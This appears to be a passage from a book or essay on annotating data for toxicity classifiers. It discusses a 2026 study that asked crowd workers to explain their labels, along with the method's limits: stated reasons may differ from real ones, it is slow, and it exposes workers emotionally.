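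All the designs that predict people's judgements infer an annotator's standard from labels or traits, and neither shows why the person gave a particular label. Asking annotators for their reasons could help builders distinguish a mistake like Omar's, made because he did not know what the triple brackets meant, from a disagreement like Ruth and Daniel's about whether scorn is ever deserved.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to describe their social identities and then rate how fair some short texts were. The workers also marked which parts of their background had mattered, highlighted the words that had influenced them and explained how the two were connected. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards. The task was about fairness rather than toxicity, but the problem is the same, since people judge the same text from different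 positions.

Workers considered different parts of their identity relevant to different texts, which a fixed list of demographic traits would miss. Some tried to imagine how a text would affect other people, and some admitted that they were badly placed to judge it. The exercise also led some to change their minds. An ordinary dataset would record only the final rating, not the person's doubts about it.

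The reason an annotator gives for a label may not be the real one. Scott Cambo, for example, saw no obvious connection between many of his own labels and the values he thought he held. Crowd workers who depend on a client's approval have an added motive to give reasons that sound acceptable. Someone like Karl, who knows what the brackets mean and agrees with them, is unlikely to give that agreement as his reason.

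The method is also slow. Workers took an average of 32 minutes to complete the exercise, so no builder could use it for the 1.6 million labels in the Wikipedia dataset. It would be more practical for a few hundred comments that annotators had already disagreed about, where a builder most needs to know the reasons for the disagreement.

Arzberger and colleagues also found that the questions could leave workers emotionally exposed. A classifier's builder would learn more about the f-word from Martin's account of being beaten up than from his rating. But he would have to relive the assault to give that account, and whoever stored it would know something he may not have told anyone in the club.
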